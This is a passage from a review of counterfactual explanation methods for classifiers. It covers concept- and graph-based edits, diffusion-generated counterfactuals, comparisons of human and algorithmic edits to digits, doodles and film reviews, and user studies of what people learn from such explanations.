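*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid et al., 2022) tests concepts on the classifier itself. It uses concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal numbers along which pictures with a concept differ from pictures without it. If a model takes a zebra for a dog, moving the picture's numbers in the direction of "stripes" can show that the stripes were too faint. For models trained on data with misleading correlations, the method could identify the correlation from a single misclassified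 picture. Unlike the list methods, it requires access to the model's internals.

### Counting objects and their relations

A plain list misses some differences that people would notice at once. Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, point out that photographs of one cyclist and of dozens get the same list. If a helmet is in the picture but not on the rider's head, the list already contains "helmet", so putting it on doesn't count as a change. The earlier framework in *Choose your Data Wisely* could include relations in each object's description, but Dimitriou and colleagues thought this still lost too much information.

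Dimitriou and colleagues instead turn each picture into a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations such as "wearing" or "on". The distance between two pictures is the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into the other, with the weights again taken from WordNet. No efficient method is known for calculating this distance exactly, so they computed approximate distances for about half of the pairs of pictures and trained a small neural network to place pictures with similar graphs near each other. For each new explanation, the algorithm finds the nearest picture from another class and works out the edits for that picture only.

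On the bird photographs, this gave 10.5 edits on average, compared with 11.7 for concept lists and 13.1 for Vandenhende and colleagues' method. On everyday scenes, graphs and lists were nearly equal, at 12.1 and 12.2 edits for scenes rich in relations and 19.7 for both in a random selection. Adding relations therefore barely shortened the explanations there, although when the two methods chose different pictures, the graph method's choice needed 3% to 5% less editing. The shortcut also makes "minimal" a loose description of what the user gets, because the network's first choice among the birds had the lowest graph distance only 19% of the time.

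Region swapping suggested that giving one Gray Catbird a striped wing would be enough to make the classifier label it a Mockingbird. Dimitriou and colleagues object that the edited bird would combine features that no Mockingbird in the data has together. Their method compares the Catbird with a real Mockingbird and lists every annotated difference. This longer list suits someone learning what Mockingbirds look like, but an engineer could not tell from it that a striped wing was enough for the classifier.

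Graphs take more computing than lists, and in some datasets they add little. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) can use plain concepts, simple groups of related concepts, or full graphs, depending on the data and the available computing power.

### Generating the changed picture

Unlike retrieval, a generator can show the original room with a cat in it. Most recent work uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. To edit a photograph, an algorithm adds enough noise to blur the details, then removes it while steering toward the new class. The classifier usually guides the steering, but ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy pictures. DiME avoids this problem by estimating a clean picture at every stage, and needs around 1,800 steps for one counterfactual. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou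 and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing image editor to make concept edits one at a time.

A method with a good generator can still make adversarial edits. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) compares DiME and two related methods with a new one that includes a step to pull each result back toward realistic images. Without that step, the new method was much more likely to produce adversarial counterfactuals.

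In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the concepts into the generator. Their method, C-VCE, has a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each number represents one named attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". The network first estimates these attributes from the noisy picture. The user then switches one, say from not smiling to smiling, and the rest of the network removes noise as if the new value were true.

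Switching a concept does not by itself keep the rest of the face unchanged, so C-VCE uses a mask, *M*. It equals 1 in regions that strongly affect the prediction of the chosen attribute and 0 elsewhere. At each step *t*, the noise to remove is

$$\epsilon = M \circ \epsilon^{(w)}(x_t, c') + (1 - M) \circ \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

*x_t* is the picture at that step, *x̂* is the original, *c′* is the new list of attributes, and ᾱ_t is how much of the original signal remains. The first term is the network's noise estimate with the concept switched, and *w* sets how strongly that term pushes toward the new value. The fraction is exactly the noise that separates the current picture from the original, so removing it leads back to the original. C-VCE therefore keeps the edit small by allowing changes only inside the mask, rather than by searching for the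 smallest edit.

Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE on celebrity portraits against L-DVCE, a diffusion method guided by a separate classifier. In adding a smile, C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller, but it succeeded slightly less often (97.9% of cases against 99.8%). A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's pictures, compared with 3.8% of L-DVCE's. These are all automatic scores, and the study covered only faces.

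It is also unclear what such a picture explains. In the smile test, the concept that the user switches is also the class that the classifier predicts. The picture shows how the generator draws a smile, which may differ from what another classifier uses to detect one. It could show more in a task such as diagnosis, where the concepts and the class differ.

The generator's training data also limit which edits it can make. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, the classifier detected one in 74.8% of L-DVCE's pictures but only 1.3% of C-VCE's. They present C-VCE's low rate as a strength, because bearded women are very rare in the data and L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. But it is a weakness for someone looking for faults in the classifier, because C-VCE almost never produces a picture that could show, as L-DVCE's do, that the classifier will detect a beard on such a face.

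Switching one concept can also change several things that a person would name separately. When Oueslati and colleagues switched women's portraits to "male", C-VCE tended to keep long hair and remove makeup, following the correlations in the data. This is one edit when counted in concepts, but a viewer may see two or three.

### Who chooses the concepts, and what they cost

Every method in this group depends on somebody's decision about what counts as a unit. For region swaps, the network's grid sets the size of the pieces, and Vandenhende and colleagues' second network determines which pieces show the same part. C-VCE takes its attributes from the people who labeled the portraits. The list and graph methods rely on annotators or on software that describes pictures, and Dimitriou and colleagues traced some uninformative edits to errors in such software. Filandrianos and colleagues recommend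 paying experts to annotate the pictures in fields such as medicine.

Readers can't tell from the explanation that a concept is missing from the list. Suppose a room classifier relies on windows, but the annotators listed only furniture. The nearest picture with the other label will probably have a window where the original has none, but the explanation will report only the difference in furniture, perhaps that the bed should become a sofa. That edit is short and easy to understand, but it is wrong about the cause. In the "computer room" case, if the annotators had listed equipment but not people, the classifier's actual habit would have been impossible to find.

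Lists can also contain concepts that the classifier never received as input. Dimitriou and colleagues applied their method to a system that predicts COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, with concepts that included respiratory symptoms and gender. Their edits, like those in earlier work on the same system, pointed to a gender bias. Because the system received only the recordings, the edits show that its predictions vary with gender in this collection, but not whether it detects gender from the sound or responds to something else that happens to differ between the men and women recorded.

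A short path in a dictionary's hierarchy may not be what people would regard as a small change. In Filandrianos and colleagues' small hierarchy, inserting an animal counts as 1 step and inserting a cat as 3, although any animal in a photograph is of some particular kind. In the invented hierarchy used above, replacing a bed with a sofa counts as 2 steps. If pillow also sits six links below the root, putting a pillow on the bed counts as 6, so the method treats replacing the bed as the smaller change. WordNet records what kind of thing an object is, but not how large it looks or how hard it would be to move.

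Dimitriou and colleagues treat graph distance as the gold standard for comparing methods and do not examine its merits, on the ground that researchers already accept it. Their network was trained to reproduce the same distance used to test it, which partly explains its lower edit counts. They also asked people to choose between retrieved pictures, but those preferences do not establish that the individual edits are weighted correctly. A direct test would have people rank single edits by size and compare the ranking with the path lengths. Filandrianos and colleagues let users change the weights of the links, which could correct a mismatch if someone measured it, but they did not use this option systematically in their experiments.

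## Studies in which people make the edits themselves

Pixel distances and path lengths in a dictionary are both guesses about what people would call a small change. Researchers can check these guesses by asking people to edit an input and measuring the edits. Delaney and colleagues did this with images and ran four algorithms on the same images, which they believe nobody had done before. People's edits were clearly larger than those of most of the algorithms. Researchers who work on text had already collected thousands of edits by people, mainly to train and test classifiers. One team compared some of these with an algorithm's edits and found that they were about the same size.

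### Correcting digits and doodles

Delaney and colleagues trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The classifiers were 98.9% and 97.0% accurate. The experiment used 50 digits and 30 doodles, picked at random from the images the classifiers got wrong. Forty-two computer science students edited the digits, and five more edited the doodles in what the paper calls a pilot.

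Participants edited an enlarged copy of each image with a pen and an eraser. They saw the correct label and the program's incorrect one, for example a 5 that the program had labeled a 3, and were asked to make changes "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of the digit group were instead asked for "the smallest possible changes needed".

The four algorithms were Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest change, CEM with its autoencoder penalty, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and Revise, which searches among the codes of a generative model. Each algorithm produced at most one edit per image, while the participants produced 2,250 edits in all. To get one human edit per image, Delaney and colleagues averaged the participants' edits of each image pixel by pixel and scored the result.

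On the digits, this averaged human edit was further from the original than the edits of the first three algorithms, by both L1 and L2. Revise changed the images more than people did by L1, but did not differ reliably from them by L2. The results for the doodles were much the same, although Revise found no counterfactual for many of them, including the helicopter that the classifier mislabelled as a mushroom.

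Students who were asked for the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the other students, but larger ones than the three algorithms that stay close to the original. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do not edit minimally even when told to. This is weaker evidence of what people want than it seems, because the students could hardly have matched the algorithms if they had tried. The algorithms had direct access to the classifier, while the students had a tool that only let them draw, erase and start over, so they could not test which edits would change the classifier's answer. They could only judge whether the 5 looked more like a 5, and they made the smallest repair they could see. They also could not use a pen to shift all 784 pixels by a few gray levels, which is the kind of edit that L2 favors.

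### How typical the edited images looked to the measures

Delaney and colleagues also computed several measures of the edited images' plausibility. They ran the classifier many times with random parts of it switched off, and recorded the average and spread of its confidence. They used Van Looveren and Klaise's autoencoder ratio, which is lower when an image resembles its new class more than its old one, and a density score, which measures how closely other images surround the edited one. They also used the edited images as the only examples for a very simple classifier, and reported its accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with well-chosen prototypes.

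| Measure | People, digits | Best algorithm, digits | People, doodles | Best algorithm, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.66, prototype method | 0.71 | 0.34, smallest-change search |
| Variation in confidence (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.23, Revise | 0.15 | 0.03, Revise |
| Autoencoder ratio (lower is better) | 0.98 | 1.00, CEM | 1.02 | 0.99, Revise |
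| Density (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.32, Revise | 0.05 | 0.12, Revise |
| Value as examples (higher is better) | 50.1 | 49.3, prototype method | 56.0 | 49.4, Revise |

People came first in six of the ten comparisons, four on the digits and two on the doodles. They led by a wide margin on average confidence, where the algorithms ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 on the digits and from 0.16 to 0.34 on the doodles. Part of that margin arises because a search rewarded for small changes gains nothing by continuing once the label has changed, so it ends near the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low. A fairer test would require the same search to reach a confidence of 0.94 and check whether its edits were still smaller than people's. They probably would be, since faint changes can often raise a neural network's confidence as well as change its label.

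Revise doesn't fit this explanation. Its edits to the digits were about as large as people's or larger, and the results looked like well-formed digits, yet the classifier's confidence in them was the lowest of all, at 0.33. So a large change was not enough to produce high confidence, and something about where people put the ink must have mattered. The study has little other evidence about the effect of the kind of edit separately from its size.

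The classifier's confidence was steadier for Revise's doodles than for people's, but this matters little because Revise's average confidence there was 0.16, less than the 0.20 that an even split among five classes would give. The density score, on which both Revise and the prototype method beat people for digits and doodles, is harder to dismiss. Two of people's wins on the digits are also very narrow (0.98 against 1.00, and 50.1 against 49.3). The claim that human edits are more representative of the new class therefore rests mostly on the classifier's confidence and on a further test that compared the edits with prototypes.

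For that test, an algorithm picked real images from each class, one at a time, so that together they matched the spread of the class as well as possible. Delaney and colleagues then measured how similar each edited image was to these prototypes, as far as the classifier is concerned:

$$k(A, B) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \ell(A) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(B)}{\|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(A)\|\;\|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(B)\|}$$

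Here *ℓ* is the classifier's error on an image, θ is the classifier's weights, and the gradient ∇ lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. The score is close to 1 if training on image *A* would adjust the weights in nearly the same direction as training on image *B*. By this measure, people's edits were on average closer to the prototypes than the edits made by each of the four algorithms, on both sets of images. Delaney and colleagues plot these averages but report no significance test for them.

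### What the participants had been asked to do

The images in this experiment already belonged to the class that participants were aiming for. Participants given a 5, for example, had to make it a clearer 5. The obvious way to do that is to make it look more like a typical 5, particularly for someone who has been asked to help a program and can't see how it works. Delaney and colleagues say the edits were meant to help the program learn later, and a typical 5 is a sensible training example. People might behave differently if they had to turn a correctly classified 5 into a 3, because making a typical 3 could mean redrawing the whole digit, but the study didn't include such images.

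In both experiments, participants added ink more often than they erased it. Delaney and colleagues connect this with a finding from psychology that people who imagine how things could have gone differently tend to add something rather than take something away. But some of the doodles were unfinished, because the people who originally drew them had 20 seconds each, and adding ink is also the correct way to fix an unfinished drawing. For example, participants finished a partial pizza that the classifier had taken for a mushroom.

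The participants also did not choose between edits. The paper's introduction says that people "actually prefer" explanations built on prototypes, but nobody in the study saw an algorithm's edit or received an explanation. The edits people make when asked to fix a drawing may differ from the ones they would find most useful in an explanation of a program's output. Delaney and colleagues added an account based on "explanation goals" to the 2023 journal version, which at least recognizes that the two tasks can differ.

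Averaging the responses raises a separate worry. If *e₁*, …, *eₙ* are the changes that *n* participants made to one image, the triangle inequality gives

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j\right\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|e_j\|$$

The left side is the distance of the averaged picture from the original, and the right side is the average distance of the individual edits from the original. Averaging cannot increase the measured distance, so it cannot have produced the finding that people make larger edits than the three minimal methods.

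Averaging the students' edits could, however, have produced the tie with Revise on L2. If two students each add a black bar of 10 pixels to the same digit, in places that don't overlap, each edit has an L1 distance of 10 and an L2 distance of about 3.2. Their average is two gray bars, 20 pixels in all at half strength, with the same L1 distance but an L2 distance of only 2.2. With more students and no overlap, L2 is divided by the square root of their number, while L1 falls only if some of them erase where others draw. The students' strokes must have overlapped a good deal, so the real effect will have been weaker, but individual students may well have changed the images more than Revise did by L2 as well as by L1.

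Averaging could also make people's edits look more typical than they were. One student's odd wobble almost disappears in an average of 42 versions, while the changes most students made remain. That may bring the picture closer to a prototype and raise the classifier's confidence. Averaging may equally have worsened people's density scores, since it blurs the digits and real digits are not blurred. The digit averages also combine edits by students who were asked for small changes with edits by students who were not. Delaney and colleagues have released the individual edits, so it would be easy to score each one and then average the scores.

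The evidence about parts that people can name is weaker than the headline result suggests. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people also look for minimal differences, but in meaning instead of pixels. They may be right, in which case adding rotor blades would be a small edit. Testing this would require counting the parts each participant changed and comparing that count with the fewest needed. The study measured edit size only in pixels. Digits have few parts that people can name, and the support for the claim about parts consists of examples from the doodles, which five people edited.

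### An algorithm that edits film reviews

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, explain a text classifier's decision by rewriting part of the input until the label changes. Their method, MiCE, first hides the words that most affect the classifier's output, puts the label at the front of the text, and trains a language model to restore the missing words, so that it learns which words go with which label. To explain a decision, MiCE hides influential words again, puts the opposite label at the front, and has the language model fill the gaps. It tries hiding different shares of the text, up to 55%, keeps the three most promising versions, and stops as soon as one of them changes the classifier's decision.

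Ross and colleagues measure the size of an edit as the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to make it, divided by the length of the original. On 5,000 film reviews, MiCE always changed the classifier's decision between positive and negative, and altered 17.3% of the words on average. Without the preparatory training, it altered 36.0%.

They then compared MiCE with edits that people had made to the same kind of review. On 76 reviews where the human edit also changed the classifier's decision, people had altered 14.9% of the words and MiCE 17.9%. In a review of 230 words, about the average length, that is 34 words for people and 41 for MiCE. Both sets of edited reviews were also about as natural as the originals, as scored by a language model.

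People's edits to digits were larger than the minimal methods', but their edits to text were slightly smaller than MiCE's. All 76 human text edits changed the classifier's decision, so wherever the person's edit was smaller, MiCE had failed to find the smallest valid edit. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing edits with nothing superfluous would take too much computation. A text edit about as small as the machine's may therefore be further from the true minimum than a pixel edit would be, because the search over pixels gets close to that minimum.

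The number 76 is surprisingly low. The human edits come from a set with 488 test reviews, and another classifier correctly labeled both the original and the edited version for 77.8% of them, or about 380. Ross and colleagues' classifier did at least as well on the original reviews, so one would expect far more than 76 to qualify. The people who made the set also edited 100 validation reviews, of which 76 could plausibly qualify, but Ross and colleagues describe theirs as test reviews.

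### What the human editors had been told

The edits in this comparison come from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To make harder tests for language models, they asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small changes to its test examples that would usually change the right answer. Those editing film reviews had to change as little as possible while keeping each review coherent and factually consistent. In one short review, the writer complained that they had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", and left the other 33 words alone.

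The reviews came from an earlier project, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers 65 cents per revision to turn negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative. The instructions told workers to make the text fit its new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Asking for minimal edits seems to be normal practice, since *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists them among the principles that researchers give to human editors.

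The text results therefore cannot show that people make small edits without being asked. They are best compared with the half of Delaney and colleagues' students who were asked for the smallest possible changes. Those students still changed more than the minimal methods did, so the instruction cannot alone explain the difference between digits and reviews.

The two studies' editors also had different goals. Delaney and colleagues' participants tried to change the program's answer while the true label stayed the same. Gardner and colleagues' editors changed the true label, and they deliberately worked without a model so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples, which don't change the true label, almost the opposite of their method.

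An edit that changes the correct label may not change the model's prediction. Kaushik and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier got 80% of the original reviews right but only 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing. Gardner and colleagues found that a stronger classifier's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original texts to 84.2% on their edits, while human readers stayed at about 94% on both. Many of these human edits are therefore invalid as counterfactual explanations, even if they look sensible. Ross and colleagues had to exclude such cases from their comparison, which makes the human edits look better as explanations than they were.

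### How much two editors agree

MiCE mostly changed different words from the human editors, altering only 29.8% of the original words that they had altered. This may be because an algorithm that looks for edits that change the classifier's prediction might alter words that a person rewriting a review has no reason to change. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on the original reviews gave a lot of weight to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which correlate with good and bad reviews but don't express an opinion. Ross and colleagues point out that MiCE's edits need not resemble human ones, since they explain the classifier.

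Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, which provides a baseline for the 29.8% figure. Counting both replacements and insertions, the two workers' edits overlapped by 25.5%. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or word pieces and fell to 16.2% for the longest ones. Kaushik and colleagues divide the shared edits by everything that either worker changed, whereas Ross and colleagues divide by what the person changed. If two editors change equal amounts, an overlap of *J* on the first measure becomes 2*J*/(1 + *J*) on the second, so 25.5% corresponds to about 41%. For replacements alone, which are closer to what Ross and colleagues counted, the overlap was 19.3%, or about 32% after conversion.

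So MiCE agreed with a human editor about as often as two human editors agreed with each other, or somewhat less. The conversion is approximate, and the workers were not the experts whose edits Ross and colleagues used. Still, a low overlap is weak evidence that the algorithm's edits differ in kind from people's, because there are many ways to change a long review's verdict and people choose different ones.

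Kaushik and colleagues sorted the workers' edits into eight common patterns. Some edits swapped or inserted an adjective, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. In subtler edits, one worker made a favorable description sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", and another turned a fantastic underground world into one that was "supposed" to be fantastic. Such edits change very few characters or words, and a reader immediately sees their effect.

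### Why a word is not like a pixel

Even the smallest edit to a text changes a word, which already means something, whereas adding anything recognizable to a doodle takes dozens of pixels. People could therefore be equally sparing with their edits in both media and still appear to change more than necessary in doodles.

Edits to text also cannot be as small as edits to pixels. An algorithm can darken a pixel by 2.6%, but it cannot replace 2.6% of a word, so text has no equivalent of a faint change spread over a whole image.

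Gardner and colleagues' project allows an unplanned comparison of edits to text and images. One of their datasets pairs a sentence with two photographs, and the model has to decide whether the sentence is true of them. The editors sometimes changed the answer by altering a word or two of the sentence, such as "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog". Other times they replaced a whole photograph with another from the web, for instance a picture of one dog with a picture of two. They describe this as "a minimal change in some concrete aspect of the image", though the new photograph differs in a huge number of pixels. The editors were experts who wanted the smallest meaningful change, and with pictures they evidently counted objects rather than pixels. Convenience may also partly explain why they swapped whole photographs, since finding a photograph is much easier than painting a second dog into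 one.

However, the algorithms differ in method as well as medium. MiCE fills its gaps with a language model, which keeps the text natural, while the smallest-change search for digits has no comparable model. Of the four image algorithms, Revise is the most similar to MiCE, because both rely on a model that has learned to generate realistic examples. Revise's edits were also the closest to people's in size. Some of the apparent difference between words and pixels may therefore come from whether the algorithm uses such a model.

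Edits to words aren't always sensible either. Ross and colleagues note that attacks on text classifiers often replace words or paraphrase sentences while preserving the meaning. In one of their own examples, MiCE changed only the rating in a glowing review, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier then called the review negative. The edit is minimal and easy to describe, but the edited review praises the film throughout and then gives it a low rating. The human editors were told to keep the text coherent, which would have ruled out this edit.

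This edit is still useful to an engineer. It led Ross and colleagues to examine 902 of the shortest edits, which changed at most 5% of the words. They found that MiCE removed or inserted numerical ratings, among other items, far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score and could classify a review without using the rest of the text. A person who rewrote the whole review consistently, including the rating, would have hidden this fault.

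### Later studies in which people edit

No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have repeated Delaney and colleagues' experiment or enlarged the doodle part beyond five people. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) is the nearest large study, but it uses tabular data. Its 340 participants completed 27,600 trials with a classifier that labels wines or mushrooms using six attributes. In some trials they predicted the classifier's decision, and in others they had to change one attribute to alter that decision. They were less accurate at altering the decision than at predicting it.

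Before the main study, 24 students thought aloud while doing the same tasks, with the instruction to change one attribute as little as possible. Unlike Delaney and colleagues' participants, they were given either a weight for each attribute or a decision tree that approximated the classifier. With the weights on the screen, some students calculated the change needed. One saw that the total had to fall by 290 and that height had a weight of 90, so height had to fall by a little over 3, and proposed reducing it by 4. Without the weights, students relied on impressions. One picked the attribute that had always seemed most important and planned to keep changing it until the decision would probably flip. Others repeated a change they had made in an earlier trial.

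This suggests another reason why people's edits can be larger than an algorithm's. Someone who isn't sure where the decision boundary lies will go well past it to be safe, even if they would prefer a smaller change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not set out to compare people with counterfactual algorithms. Their study also can't show which unit people would choose to edit, because every participant could change only one named attribute.

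Letting people see the classifier's response would remove this uncertainty. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), participants could change six attributes of bird photographs through drop-down menus and watch the prediction update. But the researchers had prepared the options in advance, so participants could only make edits that were easy to name. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could rewrite a document however they liked to lower the classifier's confidence, and they saw its predictions change as they typed. An image version of that task, with a brush that can shade as well as draw, would show whether people still add rotor blades once they discover that a faint smudge is enough to change the prediction.

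## Experiments on what people learn from each kind of edit

The edits people make show what they would change, but they might learn more from a different kind of edit. Learning experiments test this by giving groups of people different explanations and comparing how well each group does a task. In some experiments, the task is to work out how a model makes decisions, and in others it is to learn to do the model's own task.

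### A feeding game

Kuhl and colleagues compared the smallest change with a larger one in an online game. Players looked after a pack of aliens and had to work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves of each of five plants. A model then predicted a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplied the size of the pack by that rate. After every second round, players saw their last two choices next to alternatives that would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw the closest one that also occurred in the model's training data, a strict form of computed plausibility.

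The players did not know the rule behind the data. Growth rose with the number of leaves of plant 2, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference. If a player chose five leaves of plant 2, three of plant 4 and nothing else, the smallest edit that would fix the choice is to remove one leaf of plant 4, which shows exactly what was wrong. If the training data lacked the resulting combination, a player in the other group might have seen an alternative that also added leaves of plants 1 and 3, and could not have told which change mattered.

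In Kuhl and colleagues' experiment, the 40 players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs late in the game than the 34 who saw training examples. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The researchers had expected the training-data group to do better, because repeated exposure to real examples should give people a more accurate picture of the data. They analyzed 74 of the 100 people they recruited, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

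This lead is less solid than the effect sizes suggest. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly, although the gap between their packs grew over the rounds by more than chance would easily explain. Kuhl and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but their p-value for round 11, 0.012, matches an uncorrected test. Multiplying it by 12, for the 12 rounds, gives 0.14. The lead in round 12 remains significant after the same correction.

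Pack sizes also compound. If one group's packs grew by 20% a round and the other's by 10%, packs of 10 aliens would reach 30 and 18 after six rounds, and 89 and 31 after 12. A large gap at the end may come from a modest difference in feeding that began earlier.

It is also unclear how much of the rule the more successful players had learned. After the game, players said which of the five plants had mattered and which had not. Guessing would get 2.5 of the five right. When asked which plants mattered, the training-data group averaged 3.2 and the closest group 2.9, and only the first score was reliably above chance. Both groups beat chance when asked which plants did not matter. The groups did not differ significantly on either question, so the answers are not evidence that larger edits taught the rule better, or that the closest group fed its aliens better because it could say which plants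 mattered. Players could also copy a suggested meal in the next round without understanding why it was better, and the game had no final test without suggestions.

The two groups were about equally satisfied with the feedback. They rated its helpfulness 3.7 and 3.6 on average, and gave similarly close ratings for how usable it was and how useful it would be to others. Kuhl and colleagues warn that their questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect small differences.

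They suggest several reasons why the smaller edits worked better. An alternative close to the player's own choice may seem more believable, a near miss may motivate people to improve, and a suggestion that changes many things at once is harder to keep in mind. The experiment was not designed to tell these reasons apart.

The training-data group was at a disadvantage for another reason. To make the two kinds of counterfactual differ, Kuhl and colleagues first generated every combination of leaves equally often, then kept a sample of 10,922 examples, which can cover at most a third of the combinations. The missing combinations were therefore no less natural than the ones that remained. In real loan data, high incomes tend to go with certain other features, and an applicant could learn from seeing which ones. The feeding data contained no such pattern, so the restriction made edits larger without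 making them more realistic in any useful sense. The result is better evidence that unnecessary changes hinder learning than that realism does.

It has little bearing on rotor blades and faint smudges, because both groups saw changes to the same five plants, and although the changes varied in size, they were always counted in leaves.

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) used the game to compare closest counterfactuals with no explanation. Players who received counterfactuals did better and rated the system as more usable, so explanations do at least make a difference in this game. They explain that aliens make a good subject because nobody has beliefs about how to feed them. Without such beliefs there is less noise, but people also lack what they would normally use to judge whether an alternative is realistic.

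### Teaching people to recognize birds

Experiments with photographs come closer to testing whether an edit has to be meaningful. Goyal and colleagues used their region swaps to teach 26 machine learning graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. In each session, a student practiced on nine photographs of two species and then classified five more from memory. Feedback on wrong answers during practice took one of three forms. The first was only a notice that the answer was wrong. The second added a heat map of the region that mattered most to the classifier. The third highlighted the regions that a counterfactual would swap between the two birds.

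Students got 71.1% of the test photographs right with no explanation, 74.3% with heat maps and 78.8% with counterfactual regions. The advantage of counterfactual regions over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and their advantage over heat maps only at 51%. Researchers normally require 95%, and Goyal and colleagues call for further study. The experiment did not compare kinds of edit, because every counterfactual came from the same algorithm.

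*SCOUT* (2020) introduces another way of finding such regions. In its experiment, learners saw only the highlighted regions of the practice photographs, so they could not pick up clues from the rest of the bird. They reached 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for learners who saw whole photographs and 60% for those who saw random regions. Showing less of the bird evidently helped when the algorithm chose the regions. But the test covered only one pair of species, which may have had an unusually obvious difference.

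Vandenhende and colleagues ran a broader version with 155 pairs of species and 25 crowd workers. Before the training, the workers answered "Don't know" for every bird. They then studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything outside the chosen regions was blurry, and classified ten birds without help. The regions came from *SCOUT*, Goyal and colleagues' method, or Vandenhende and colleagues' method, which favors swaps between matching parts. Workers saw only the first edit each method chose.

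This design keeps the unit and size of the edit roughly constant. Each edit swaps one region for another, and what varies is how often the two regions show the same part of the bird. One version of the experiment used randomly selected photographs. For the other, Vandenhende and colleagues picked the pairs on which their method most outperformed the others at matching parts.

| Source of the regions | Accuracy, random photographs | Accuracy, photographs picked for better matching |
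|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| *SCOUT* | 77.4% | 62.8% |

The comparison on random photographs is fairer, and it shows an advantage of only three or four percentage points. Vandenhende and colleagues report no significance test, and because only 25 people each answered many questions, the results provide less information than the number of answers suggests. The second comparison uses cases chosen because the other methods did badly on them, so it cannot show how large the benefit usually is. It is more useful for testing the explanation, because mismatched parts are more common in those cases. Workers who saw Vandenhende and colleagues' regions did only slightly better than before, while the other workers' scores fell by 12 to 15 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

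The blurring probably made mismatched parts more harmful, because someone who sees only one bird's wing and another bird's head cannot compare the birds on either part. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, learners who saw a mismatched swap could still look at the rest of both birds.

The better scores probably came from the matching itself rather than from the same-part term choosing more informative regions. With a single donor photograph, as in the teaching experiment, the term lowered the share of regions near an annotated part from 54.6% to 52.1% over all the swaps needed to change the label.

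These experiments support semantic edits only for helping people learn a task. The workers had to learn how two species differ, and Vandenhende and colleagues never asked them to predict what the classifier would do. The results favor sensible swaps over senseless ones, but no group saw a minimal pixel edit, so the experiments don't show how either kind of swap compares with one.

### Typical drawings and contrasting ones

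Another way to explain a decision about an image is to show other images from the training data. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested this with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website that asks people to draw an object and has a program guess what it is. When the program failed to recognize a drawing of a helicopter, for example, some users would see other people's typical drawings of helicopters, while others would see similar-looking drawings of different objects, chosen for contrast.

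Users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Contrasting drawings did not always improve users' opinions of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes surprised people by exposing the program's limitations.

That is a drawback only if the aim is to make people think well of the program. The outcomes here are people's feelings about the program, and thinking better of a program that has just failed does not necessarily mean judging it more accurately.

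Delaney and colleagues treat the contrasting drawings as counterfactual explanations, and the result fits with the prototype-like images that their own participants drew. However, both groups in Cai and colleagues' experiment saw whole drawings by other people rather than edited versions of their own, and these differed from the user's drawing in many ways. The experiment compared showing the intended class with showing another class, so it didn't test how much of a drawing an explanation should change.

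### Categories and numbers

In tabular data, some features are categories, such as a full or empty stomach, and others are numbers, such as body weight. A change from full to empty has only one possible size, while a change in weight can be any size, and people have to remember where the threshold was. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people learn more easily about categories than about numbers.

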